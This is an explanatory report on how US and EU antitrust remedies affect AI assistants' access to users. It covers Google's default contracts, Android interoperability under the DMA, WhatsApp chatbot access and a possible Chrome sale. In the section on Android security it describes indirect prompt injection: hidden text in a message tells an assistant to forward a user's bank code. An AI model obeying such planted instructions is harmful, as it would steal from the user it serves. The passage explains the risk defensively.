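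Google's default contracts must now end within a year. Google had proposed longer contracts that partners could leave every year without a fee. The enforcers replied that Google could discourage partners from leaving, for example by raising its payments each year. Judge Mehta sided with the enforcers because Google's partners had usually renewed their contracts without seriously considering other companies. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) noted that the limit also covers AI apps and gives AI companies a regular chance to compete.

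Samsung's contract for Gemini was the kind of deal Mehta rejected. It was due to run until the end of 2027, with an option to leave each year. The judgment forbids Google to sign or "maintain" such contracts, so under its wording the Samsung contract could not continue in that form in the United States.

The December judgment was also stricter about Google's deals with Apple than the enforcers had expected. They had read the September opinion as letting Google buy the Safari default on every iPhone, but Mehta told them he had not meant that. Google must now let Apple choose defaults separately for each device and each feature, such as Safari or Siri. *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (Melamed, 2025) had called the September remedies well tailored, except for the scope of the ban on Google's illegal conduct.

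### An invented auction

This example uses made-up numbers to show what each remedy can and can't do. Suppose a phone maker auctions the right to be the default assistant on its phones' assistant button for one year, and users will ask 100 million questions through that button. Three developers with equally good assistants bid. The incumbent earns 5 cents a question because it has more advertisers, while the larger rival earns 3 cents and the smaller rival 2 cents.

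The incumbent can bid up to $5 million without losing money, the larger rival $3 million and the smaller rival $2 million. The incumbent wins by offering slightly more than $3 million and keeps nearly $2 million as profit. The larger rival loses, although its answers are just as good. The incumbent might bid more than $5 million if losing the button would help a rival threaten its other business.

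Banning exclusivity helps a rival that wants only some of a phone's entry points. Suppose the 100 million questions come equally through five entry points. Under an all-or-nothing contract, a rival that wanted one of them would have to compensate the phone maker for losing $3 million across all five. Without exclusivity, it only has to outbid the incumbent for that entry point, which is worth at most $1 million to the incumbent. At 3 cents a question, the larger rival still couldn't match that value, because 20 million questions would earn it only $600,000. But if it earned 6 cents a question from people searching with photos, the camera button would bring it $1.2 million, enough to outbid the incumbent.

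Annual bidding helps a rival that is improving quickly. If the larger rival's revenue rose to 6 cents a question after a year, it could win the whole phone at the next auction with a bid just above $5 million. Under a three-year contract, it would have to wait two more years to bid. But if its revenue stayed at 3 cents, the incumbent would win every year. The one-year limit applies only to Google, so a rival could offer the phone maker a longer contract and have more time to recover its costs.

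A payment ban would stop the incumbent from bidding. The larger rival could then win with a bid slightly above $2 million, and the phone maker would earn about $1 million less. But the phone maker might decide that its customers expect the incumbent and keep it as the default without payment. The incumbent would then save more than $3 million and lose no users.

With a choice screen, each user would pick an assistant, so the phone maker would have no default to sell. If nine in ten users picked the incumbent because they already knew its name, it would still get 90 million questions, without paying the phone maker.

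### Why Mehta refused a payment ban and choice screens

Mehta accepted that a ban on Google's payments could open the search market. Tasneem Chipty, the enforcers' economist, predicted that as much as 31% of the market could shift to competitors. She also thought a ban would make Apple more likely to build a search engine, and Eddy Cue of Apple did not dispute that Google's payments had discouraged this. But Mehta found the 31% figure too speculative, because Chipty had assumed that Google's partners would switch to a rival that paid them but acknowledged that they might not do so at first.

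His main concern was that Google's partners would have the same problem as the phone maker in the example. If they kept Google as the default without payment, Google would save tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone and could spend the money on extending its lead. If they switched, they would probably earn less, because rivals would no longer have to bid against Google. Economists for both sides expected payments to fall, at least initially.

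Lower payments could also affect consumers. Samsung said it might have to raise prices or remove features, and AT&T said the money helped it make phones more affordable. Both companies receive Google's payments, so they had good reason to stress the harm. Mehta could not say with certainty that a particular harm would occur, but he thought the risk was large enough to refuse to ban the payments.

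Some of these harms are alternatives, so adding them together at their worst would overstate the harm of a ban. A phone maker that kept Google would lose money, but its customers would have the same search engine as before. Switching to Bing would recover part of the lost income but leave some customers with a search engine they liked less.

Mehta also mentioned a milder option, which would let Google pay to have its product on a phone but not to make it the default. For assistants, Google could then pay Samsung to install Gemini but not to connect it to the side button. The enforcers had not proposed this as an alternative, and Mehta thought he had too little evidence to consider it.

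Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies do not meaningfully address the payments at the centre of the case. In the invented auction, that criticism holds for a rival that earns less per question than Google, but is too harsh if the rival earns more from a particular entry point or is catching up quickly.

The enforcers also wanted choice screens for search engines on Google's devices and in Chrome. Users would have chosen a search engine when they first used a device and again every year. Mehta was reluctant to dictate product design, and he also objected that the enforcers had never claimed it was illegal for Google to use its own search engine in its own products.

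He also doubted that choice screens would work. Android phones in the EU have had them since 2020, and a recent study estimated that they had reduced Google's share by between 0.5 and 1.5%. The European design may be partly to blame. But Cue testified that a choice screen was "not going to matter" until one of the alternatives offered something new and valuable.

### What happened when people tried Bing

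*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) provides good experimental evidence on why defaults matter. The experiment began in spring 2024 with 1,461 people in the United States who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge browser on a computer. A browser extension recorded their searches for about two months. At the start, 96% of participants did most of their searches on Google.

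The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing, which suggests that most people stay with Google because they think they prefer it, and that the effort of changing a setting matters little.

Researchers offered a group of Google users money to use Bing for two weeks. When the offer was $10, 58% switched. After the two weeks, the researchers asked them to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. In a later survey, two thirds of the people who had stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

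The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to switch back. About 81% accepted, and 46% of those people were still using Bing two months later. When asked why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered.

A default can therefore protect Google by keeping people from discovering that they like another search engine. It can also leave people with a search engine they don't want. The researchers built a model from these results to estimate how different remedies would change Google's share of desktop searches, counting only Google and Bing.

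| Remedy | Google's share | Change in benefit to each user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | None |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 87.6% | Gain of $0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | Loss of $72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | Gain of $0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | Gain of $0.01 |

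The estimated loss to users from making Bing the default is so large because the model treats 34% of people as never changing their default, however much they prefer Google. The estimate also depends on how strong a preference for one search engine the model allows. Allowing stronger preferences raised the estimated loss to about $110.

Mehta cited an earlier version of this estimate as a reason for refusing a payment ban. The estimate approximates the effect of a ban only if Bing buys the default in every browser, but Mehta thought many of Google's partners would keep Google, at least at first. It is therefore better read as an estimate of the harm from a complete switch to Bing than as a forecast of a ban's effects.

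A delayed choice screen does much better in the model because people try Bing before they choose. The enforcers' plan would have shown the screen on first use, before most people had tried a rival. Allcott and colleagues admit that the delayed screen would be hard to put into practice, since someone would have to make a rival the default for the first two weeks.

The data-sharing result is discouraging for the remedies that Mehta did order. In the model, most people never notice the small improvement in Bing's results because they don't use Bing. Even large changes in quality had little clear effect. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points. That fall could have been chance, but the true fall might have been as large as 9 points.

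But this more speculative part of the study covers only search and click data. It leaves out the list of web pages that Google must also share in the United States. That list should help a company with a small index more than it helps Microsoft.

The study also has more general limits. Its participants were online survey takers who were more educated than US adults as a whole. Microsoft supplied the search logs behind the data-sharing estimates. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

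### How far do these results apply to AI assistants?

The finding that people need to try a product before they value it probably applies to assistants too. But Google was the familiar name in search, whereas ChatGPT was better known among chatbots in early 2025. When Google paid Samsung to make Gemini the default, it introduced people to a less familiar product, much as paying people to use Bing did in the study.

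Google's payments could therefore make the chatbot market more competitive for a while, by giving ChatGPT's users a reason to try something else. They could also help Google extend its dominance from search to assistants, which Mehta wanted to prevent. Which effect is larger depends on how popular Gemini becomes and whether smaller companies can still buy the placements Google wants. Perplexity would gain more from a default than ChatGPT would, because fewer people have tried it, but it has less money to pay for one.

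Choice screens mostly confirm Google's lead in search, since people choose the engine they know. A choice screen for AI assistants would probably have favoured ChatGPT in 2025 and done little for Perplexity or Claude.

Defaults may matter less for chatbots than for search engines. ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, though Apple had only begun building it into its devices that December. People had gone to the website or installed the app themselves. Users have a harder time choosing which assistant opens when they press a phone's button or speak a command, because the phone maker controls those functions.

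The study found that switching took negligible effort on a computer but warns that it could take more on a phone. An assistant that remembers past conversations or manages someone's calendar may be harder still to leave, so the first default a person gets could matter for years. But people may notice a bad answer from a chatbot more readily than a badly ordered page of links. The experiment tested neither possibility.

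Rivals may also be able to reach users by paying them directly. An offer of $1 for two weeks raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%. A few free months of a paid subscription might work similarly for an AI developer, without it having to outbid Google for the button on a manufacturer's phones.

### Which assistants have bought places on phones?

AI companies were already making deals with phone makers before the judgment.

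| Deal | What the assistant received | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Motorola, June 2024 | The Gemini app on the home screen of four phones | Not exclusive; due to end in September 2025 |
| OpenAI and Apple, December 2024 | ChatGPT built into Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features | The companies share revenue |
| Google and Samsung, January 2025 | Gemini preinstalled and opened by the side button or a voice command | Not exclusive; due to run until the end of 2027 |
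| Perplexity and Motorola, by April 2025 | An app preinstalled on new phones | Not exclusive; no place on the home screen and no voice command |
| Google and Apple, January 2026 | Gemini models to power Siri | Announced after the judgment |

These deals show that Google did not shut rival assistants out completely. But Gemini was on the home screen of Motorola's phones, while Perplexity's app was not. Motorola did plan to include Perplexity, along with Copilot, in its own assistant, which users would open with a dedicated button.

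Google also attached conditions to its payments. In 2024 it paid Motorola to promote Google services, including Gemini, and Motorola could not spend that money on marketing other companies' assistants. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity told the court that phone makers would have "true freedom" only when they could pick the best AI product without risking their income from Google.

The judgment is harder to apply to the Siri deal. Google cannot pay Apple to make Gemini the default in Siri on condition that Apple also uses it elsewhere, and any such deal must end within a year. But if Apple is paying Google for a model that runs inside Apple's own assistant, Google is a supplier, and limits on what it may pay for defaults do little to restrain it. OpenAI or Anthropic would then have to compete for the contract on quality, price and privacy, and Google's search profits would matter mainly if Google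 used them to offer Apple a low price.

It is too early to say whether annual bidding is working. The judgment took effect in February 2026, so one-year contracts signed under it would not start to expire until February 2027. Some of Google's older search deals were due to end earlier, with Samsung and Verizon in September 2025 and with Mozilla on 1 December 2026.

A renewal would not by itself show that Google had faced real competition. Google might win because it had the best product, paid the most, or was the only serious bidder. The court's published opinion redacts the amounts that Google pays for Gemini. Unless the Technical Committee or the enforcers publish more about the bidding, outsiders may find it hard to tell these explanations apart.

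### The appeals over payments

Federal enforcers asked the appeals court in July 2026 to reverse Mehta's decision on payments, and the states have made the same request, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) and Law360.

The hypothetical auction helps explain their case. The incumbent wins because it earns 5 cents a question and its nearest rival earns 3. If Google's illegal contracts helped create a gap like that, letting Google bid freely lets it keep using an advantage it gained by breaking the law. Mehta accepted that Google's revenue came partly from its illegal conduct.

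Google still maintains that its partners chose the best search engine. Apple's Eddy Cue told Judge Mehta that losing revenue under a ban on default payments would affect Apple's ability to create new products, and Samsung said it might struggle to continue its business. Apple's argument is less persuasive than Mozilla's fears for Firefox, since Apple can absorb the loss much more easily.

The legal question is how much this hardship should count. Mehta refused to ban payments largely because of the effect on Google's partners. Three months later, in December, Google complained that one-year contracts would restrict those same partners. He replied that courts must order effective relief "whatever the adverse effect of such a decree on private interests", quoting *du Pont*, the decision the Justice Department relies on.

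The enforcers can use this contrast, although renegotiating a contract every year is only inconvenient, while losing most of its income could close a small browser company. Google can also point out that Mehta gave harm to consumers as a separate reason. In the Microsoft case, the D.C. Circuit said a judge's discretion does not extend to remedies "so likely to harm consumers". Google could therefore lose the argument about its partners and still be allowed to pay them.

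If the appeals court sends the question back, Mehta could hear evidence on the milder option of letting Google pay for a place on a phone but not for the default. He might also have the results of the first annual renewals, which would show whether any AI company had outbid Google.

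## Can rival AI assistants get equal access to phones and messaging apps?

Even when installed on an Android phone, a rival assistant can be much less useful than Gemini, because Google lets Gemini do things that most other assistants can't. Users can install ChatGPT, for example, but can't wake it by voice from across the room or have it fill in a form in another app. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open these functions to rivals. It has also made Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp while it investigates. Elsewhere, access mostly depends on what platform owners choose to allow.

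### Booking a taxi by voice

Suppose a man is cooking, with his phone locked on the counter, and wants a taxi to a restaurant that a friend suggested in a message. He can say "Hey Google" and ask Gemini to book it, because a low-power chip in the phone listens for those words even when the display is off. Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that Google doesn't let other developers' assistants be activated this way. To use a rival assistant, the man would have to dry his hands, unlock the phone and open the app.

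The assistant must then find out which restaurant Anna meant. Android's AppSearch system lets an assistant search data from many apps in one place, but Google gives this access only to the default assistant. A phone can have only one default at a time, so a rival can't use AppSearch alongside Gemini. If Anna's message is already on the screen, the user can long-press the home button to let Google's tools read it, but Google reserves that shortcut too.

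The assistant then has to book the taxi. An app can use a channel called App Functions to offer an assistant specific actions, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting. If the taxi app doesn't offer a booking action, Gemini can use Computer Control, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and taps through it as a person would. A rival without these tools might find the restaurant's address, but the man would have to order the taxi himself. The assistant also has to keep running in the background to tell him when the driver arrives.

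Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that a gap at any one of these stages makes fair competition unrealistic. That is too strong for chatbots in general, since people ask ChatGPT many questions that involve none of these stages, but it is about right for the taxi, because an assistant that can do everything except make the booking saves the man little work.

### What the Android decision requires

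The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 covers 11 Android features and lets Google require certification before a rival can use five of them.

| Feature | What a rival assistant gets | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Users can open it with a long press and show it what is on the screen | No |
| Wake word | Users can call it by voice, even when the display is off | No |
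| App data stored on the phone | It can search, in one place, the data that apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | It can offer help unprompted, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | It can receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | It can carry out actions that other apps offer, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
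| Screen automation | It can operate other apps in a virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | It can change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | It can use Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone, on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| Its own on-device models | It can run them with the same access to hardware as Google's models | No |
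| Background running | It can keep working on the same terms as Google's apps | No |

Google must provide all of this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It can't require an assistant to be the default to get access, so a company that loses the bidding for a phone's assistant button can still offer the same functions as the winner. Manufacturers can still preinstall apps and sell default positions, so Gemini may still be the first assistant most people try.

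When Google adds something new to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services. The decision does not cover completely new kinds of features. Google would still have a general duty under the DMA to share those, but without detailed terms like the decision's.

The changes are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, and the Commission expects users to start benefiting in July. The April draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of them. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words on one phone. Until then, people who want to activate a rival by voice may have to give up "Hey Google". This could discourage them from trying one, and the Bing experiment suggests that trying a product changes people's minds.

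### Who certifies the rivals?

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start taking applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks, so a developer that applies on the first day should have an answer by the end of May, two months before the deadline for the features.

The five features that may need certification are among the most valuable to a rival. In the taxi example, they cover searching for Anna's message and making the booking. Wolters Kluwer objects that the conditions are vague. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Google will define what these phrases mean in practice.

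The Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. But Google approves those third parties, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can revoke certificates. It can also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. The power to suspend seems necessary, since a malicious assistant could do a lot of damage in a week, but it would be safer if it were held by someone who doesn't compete with the assistant.

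In an earlier decision about Apple's devices, the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which companies benefit from interoperability. According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely reason for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That is a good reason to screen assistants, but it doesn't explain why Google should run the screening.

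EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), written before the decision, proposed a different test. Any app would get basic access, but deep access to the system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Google would then no longer judge which apps qualify. However, the law covers digital products in general, so regulators would probably need to add tests for the ways AI agents in particular can fail.

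Outsiders will also find it harder to check Google's work than they would have under the draft. Google must now publish only its final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more. For several features, the decision describes the result Google must achieve but no longer requires an API, a documented interface that developers can test themselves. This gives Google's engineers some useful freedom but leaves more of the checking to the Commission.

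### Does opening Android make phones less secure?

Google objects that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access to Android, and that the decision gives outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* gives no figures on how many unsafe assistants this vetting has stopped. ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reported the same complaint from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs.

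Apple (2026) made a more detailed case in its response to the April draft. One of its main worries is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an assistant will read. Suppose a stranger sends the man in the kitchen a message with hidden text telling any assistant to forward his latest bank code to a certain number. An assistant searching his messages for the restaurant could mistake the text for his own instruction. It may only give him a strange answer if it can't send messages, but if it can, it could forward the code and he could lose money.

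Gemini faces the same kind of attack, so the risk doesn't come only from unfamiliar companies. But a person who gives three assistants access to the same messages is exposed to a flaw in any of them. If each independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 3%. Someone who instead replaced Gemini with a better-protected rival would be safer. The effect on security therefore depends on which assistants people choose and how many they use at once.

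Apple also argued that the draft relied almost entirely on consent screens, and that people can't sensibly manage permanent permissions for several apps that interact. This seems right, since few people could predict what an assistant might do after reading a malicious message. Apple also complained that Google would be unable to exclude a company it knew was behaving badly.

The final decision addresses part of this criticism through certification and the power to suspend. The Commission also notes that users must consent to each kind of access and that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*), but no one can promise that about software that acts on text written by strangers.

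Live input from the microphone, camera and screen is missing from the five features that may need certification. The Commission may have left it out because ordinary apps can already ask to use a microphone or camera. But a continuous feed can pick up conversations with people who haven't consented, so a careless assistant maker could do harm even if its assistant takes no action in another app.

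Apple suggested having the operating system's own agent carry out requests from rival assistants. For example, a rival could ask for a taxi to Anna's restaurant, and the phone's agent would look up the relevant message and book the taxi without showing the rival the user's other messages. This would reduce what a compromised assistant could steal or do. It would also put the platform's agent between every rival and its users, letting the platform decide which requests are safe and how well to carry them out.

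Both companies have an obvious interest in the outcome. Apple wrote that the Android measures have no legal effect on it, but also that applying them to the iPhone would be unlawful. Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* describes their security argument as the core of a months-long lobbying campaign. That description may well be fair, but prompt injection is a real problem regardless of who raises it. Giving more assistants wider permissions probably adds some risk, and how much will depend on how good the certification tests are.

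### Google's appeal

Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul all or part of the Android decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Google announced the challenge the next day, together with its appeal over search data. It has argued publicly that the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", Schwartz reported.

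Google has to keep preparing for August 2027 unless the court suspends the decision. Besides the main DMA fine, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily sales. A late ruling in Google's favor would do less lasting damage here than in the search case, because Google could close the functions again, but developers that had built products on them would lose their investment.

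### WhatsApp as a way to reach users

A chatbot can also reach people inside a messaging app they already use. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The assistants used the same service that businesses such as travel agents use to answer customers. Users typed to them, so they didn't need a wake word or access to other apps.

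In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026, while keeping its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. A travel company could still run an AI support bot, but an AI developer could no longer offer its assistant as the main service.

Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated. The Commission opened its own case the same month, excluding Italy, and extended it to Italy in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

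Meta tried to resolve the EU case by letting rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee was, at first sight, equivalent to the ban. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported Ribera's view that competitors could not sustain the fee, though she didn't give the amount. Even a small charge per reply adds up quickly for a chatbot. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents, sending 20 replies a day to one person would cost the developer about $12 a month. By comparison, a travel agent might send the same customer ten messages a year.

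On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. The order is an interim measure under ordinary EU competition law. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that such measures are meant to prevent serious and irreparable harm before a final decision. The Commission therefore had to show only that Meta appeared to be breaking the law. According to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*, the Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently given Meta a dominant position in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023.

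Meta argued that rivals don't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp is fairly persuasive for ChatGPT, which has its own app and an enormous number of users, but much less so for a startup whose assistant is available only through WhatsApp. Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. That complaint is reasonable for OpenAI, but charging only the largest AI companies would have resolved it.

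Meta said it would appeal. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and no settlement has replaced it. Meta is still enforcing the ban where regulators haven't intervened. On 4 December 2026, it gave Twin, a Paris startup with a personal assistant on WhatsApp, 30 days to stop sending ordinary replies outside the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*). Twin can keep its European users, but for now it can't use WhatsApp to grow in most of the world.

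### xAI's case against Apple and OpenAI

In the United States, the AI developer xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Apple and OpenAI over access to iPhones in a Texas federal court in August 2025. xAI alleged that Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's AI features, giving OpenAI a stream of user requests that no rival could match. It also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement wasn't exclusive. The judge let the case proceed that autumn without deciding who was right.

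xAI has to prove that the deal shut rivals out of a substantial part of a market, which is difficult when anyone can install Grok. Apple's January 2026 agreement to use Gemini models in Siri also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI has locked up the iPhone, although it does nothing for xAI. The stronger part of the claim is that an installed app can't do what a built-in assistant can. In the EU, a developer can rely on the DMA for that argument without proving that a contract harmed competition.

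The Android decision binds only Google. Scott Morton, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, sees the iPhone as the remaining gap in Europe. She argues that Apple's compliance with the DMA will determine whether the Commission needs to investigate Apple's partnership with Google. If the iPhone stayed closed to rival assistants while Gemini powered Siri, Google's models would have a privileged position on nearly every phone in Europe.

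### Which developers gain?

The Android decision should help OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity most, because they have capable assistants but no phone operating system. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. These companies can also afford the engineers needed to build the new functions and pass certification. A small European company could license a strong model from one of them and compete on privacy or a local language, for example, but it would have to meet the same certification standards.

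Some of the winners don't compete at the frontier. The maker of Home Assistant, which people use to control lights and heating, had complained to the Commission that Google reserved wake-word detection for Gemini. Open Home Foundation's *A big win for Android interoperability* celebrates the result. Wake words don't require certification, so a modest project like this could benefit without proving that its software has advanced reasoning.

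Scott Morton expected the April draft to prevent a monopoly in AI services and attract AI investment to Europe if the Commission finalised and enforced it. She worries that an assistant with more users learns more from them, so a lead on phones could become a lead in quality. But ChatGPT became popular without deep access to Android, so Google might not have won the market even if the Commission had done nothing. The final decision also starts later than the draft would have and gives Google more control.

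The draft certification terms, due in February, will show how much of that control Google intends to use. For example, OpenAI could easily afford expensive yearly audits, but their cost could keep a company as small as Twin from offering a service such as taxi booking.

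## What would breaking up Google have changed for AI developers?

US enforcers asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, and possibly Android later, to stop it from using them to favour its own search engine and AI products. Mehta refused both requests. A sale could have helped AI developers reach users, but which developers benefited, and how much, would have depended on the buyer. OpenAI, which already had most of the chatbot users, was one of the interested companies.

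### Why Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome

The enforcers wanted Google to sell Chrome along with Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome shares with many other browsers. Under their proposal, Google could not have released a new browser during the judgment's term without the court's permission.

Google makes its own search engine the default in Chrome, and that default accounts for 20% of US searches, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Rivals can bid against Google for the default in Safari, but not for the one in Chrome. Even so, Tasneem Chipty, the enforcers' economist, expected a sale of Chrome to move only 7% of the market to rivals, compared with as much as 31% for a ban on default payments. If her 7% refers to all US searches, about a third of the searches made through Chrome's default would have gone to rivals.

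Mehta agreed that the Chrome default contributes to Google's dominance and that courts can order a company to sell something it acquired lawfully. But the D.C. Circuit requires stronger proof for a structural remedy, a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its dominance, but so had its search quality, innovations and brand. After two trials, Mehta could not attribute enough of that dominance to the contracts to justify a sale.

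This test is hard for enforcers to meet when a company's illegal conduct also improves its product, as Mehta acknowledged Google's had. The longer such conduct lasts, the harder it is to tell how much of the company's success came from it.

The enforcers quoted the Supreme Court's description of divestiture as the "surer, cleaner remedy", from *du Pont*. In that case, du Pont had broken the law by buying shares in General Motors, so selling them would undo the offence. Google had built Chrome itself, and selling it would not undo the contracts with Apple and Samsung.

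Mehta also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy". Chrome relies on Google's systems for signing users in, storing their data and protecting them from attacks. It also uses private Google software for translation, automatic updates and warnings about dangerous websites. Parisa Tabriz, the Google executive in charge of Chrome, feared that a sale would leave "a shadow of current Chrome". Jason Nieh, an expert witness for Google, thought it would be "hard, if not impossible" to recreate this infrastructure.

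Google's side had good reason to stress these problems. A buyer could also have paid Google to keep running some of the services for a few years, but the court would then have had to make sure Google served its new competitor properly. A sale is supposed to spare the court this kind of supervision, so needing it would have removed much of the appeal.

Mehta's geographical objection is less convincing. He pointed out that more than 80% of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the US market. That reasoning would make it hard to order the sale of almost any successful internet product.

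### The contingent sale of Android

The enforcers wanted to revisit Google's ownership of Android five years after the judgment. If they showed then that competition had not increased substantially in search or search ads, Google would have had to sell Android. Google could have avoided the sale by proving that owning Android had not contributed significantly to the lack of competition. The enforcers hoped the threat of a sale would discourage Google from evading the other remedies.

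Mehta quickly dismissed the idea of making Google sell Android. The enforcers had never claimed that Google's ownership of Android harmed competition in the two markets, and they offered no evidence that a sale was feasible. Chipty, their own witness, agreed that the proposal "seemed to go too far".

The proposal would also have suited AI developers badly, because its test for whether Google had to sell Android was based on competition in search. Google could have kept Android if Bing had gained many users, even if Gemini had become the only assistant that worked properly on Android phones, and could have lost it if search had stayed concentrated, even with fierce competition among assistants. No sale could have happened before the end of 2030, whereas in Europe Google is due to open Android to rival assistants by August 2027 without selling anything.

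### Who would have bought Chrome?

Nick Turley said at the hearing that OpenAI would buy Chrome, "as would many other parties" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome browser, ChatGPT chief says*, 2025). TechSpot reported that OpenAI wanted to turn Chrome into an "AI-first" browser.

In August 2025, three weeks before the ruling, Perplexity offered to buy Chrome for $34.5 billion, almost four times Perplexity's own valuation at the end of 2024. It said outside investors would provide the money and promised to keep Google as Chrome's default search engine.

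A new owner of Chrome would have controlled the browser's default search engine and decided which AI agents got access to the browser. A browser is a good place to run an agent because the agent can read the page on the screen and click on things using accounts the person has already signed in to. The owner could also have recorded which pages people visit, which is useful for ranking search results.

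| Owner of Chrome | Default search engine | Who gets the browsing data | Which AI agent comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | Google | Gemini |
| OpenAI | Probably ChatGPT search | OpenAI | Probably ChatGPT |
| Perplexity | Google, under the 2025 offer | Perplexity | Probably Perplexity's |
| An independent company | The highest bidder, probably Google | The new owner | The highest bidder's, or the user's choice |

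OpenAI had the most to offer as a competitor to Google Search. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted that OpenAI had struggled to distribute its search product, a problem that owning Chrome would have solved. But OpenAI would suddenly have had to answer far more searches while its index was still incomplete and the syndication remedy covered only some of its queries.

Selling Chrome to OpenAI could easily have been worse for other AI developers than leaving it with Google, because the sale would have given the leading chatbot the leading browser. The judgment's ban on exclusive deals binds only Google, so OpenAI could have kept Claude and Perplexity out of Chrome's best positions. The court could have required OpenAI to give rivals access as a condition of the sale, but it would then have been regulating a company that had not broken the law.

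OpenAI would also have taken control of Chromium, which Microsoft and Perplexity use for their browsers. Because Chromium is open source, both companies could have copied the code and developed it without OpenAI, but they would have had to pay for more of the maintenance themselves.

Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30% by August 2026, according to Economic Liberties, and its app had 950 million monthly users, compared with ChatGPT's 1 billion. These figures make selling Chrome to OpenAI look less dangerous in hindsight and strengthen the argument for making Google sell it. It is unclear how much of Gemini's growth came from Chrome, because Google also improved its models and paid Samsung to put Gemini on its phones.

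A sale to Perplexity would have done more to spread users among AI developers, since Perplexity had few users. But Google would have remained Chrome's default search engine, at least initially. Perplexity's promise to keep that default suggests that it mainly wanted a place for its assistant and agent. Perplexity would also have had to run a browser for billions of people with far less money and infrastructure than Google, so Mehta's worries about quality and security apply more to this sale than to the others.

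Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, still favours an independent owner for Chrome. It argued in a brief, covered in MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026), that such an owner could put browser users first in privacy decisions. An independent owner would also have no assistant of its own to favour, so any AI developer could compete for a place in Chrome.

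But an independent Chrome would have needed income. Mozilla gets much of its income by selling Firefox's default to Google, and a new owner of Chrome would probably have tried the same. Since Mehta let Google keep paying for defaults, Google could have bought back Chrome's. Having to pay and bid again every year would have been some improvement, but most people would have seen the same search engine right after the sale. The enforcers had also asked for a payment ban, which would have prevented this but left the new owner with much less money to maintain the browser.

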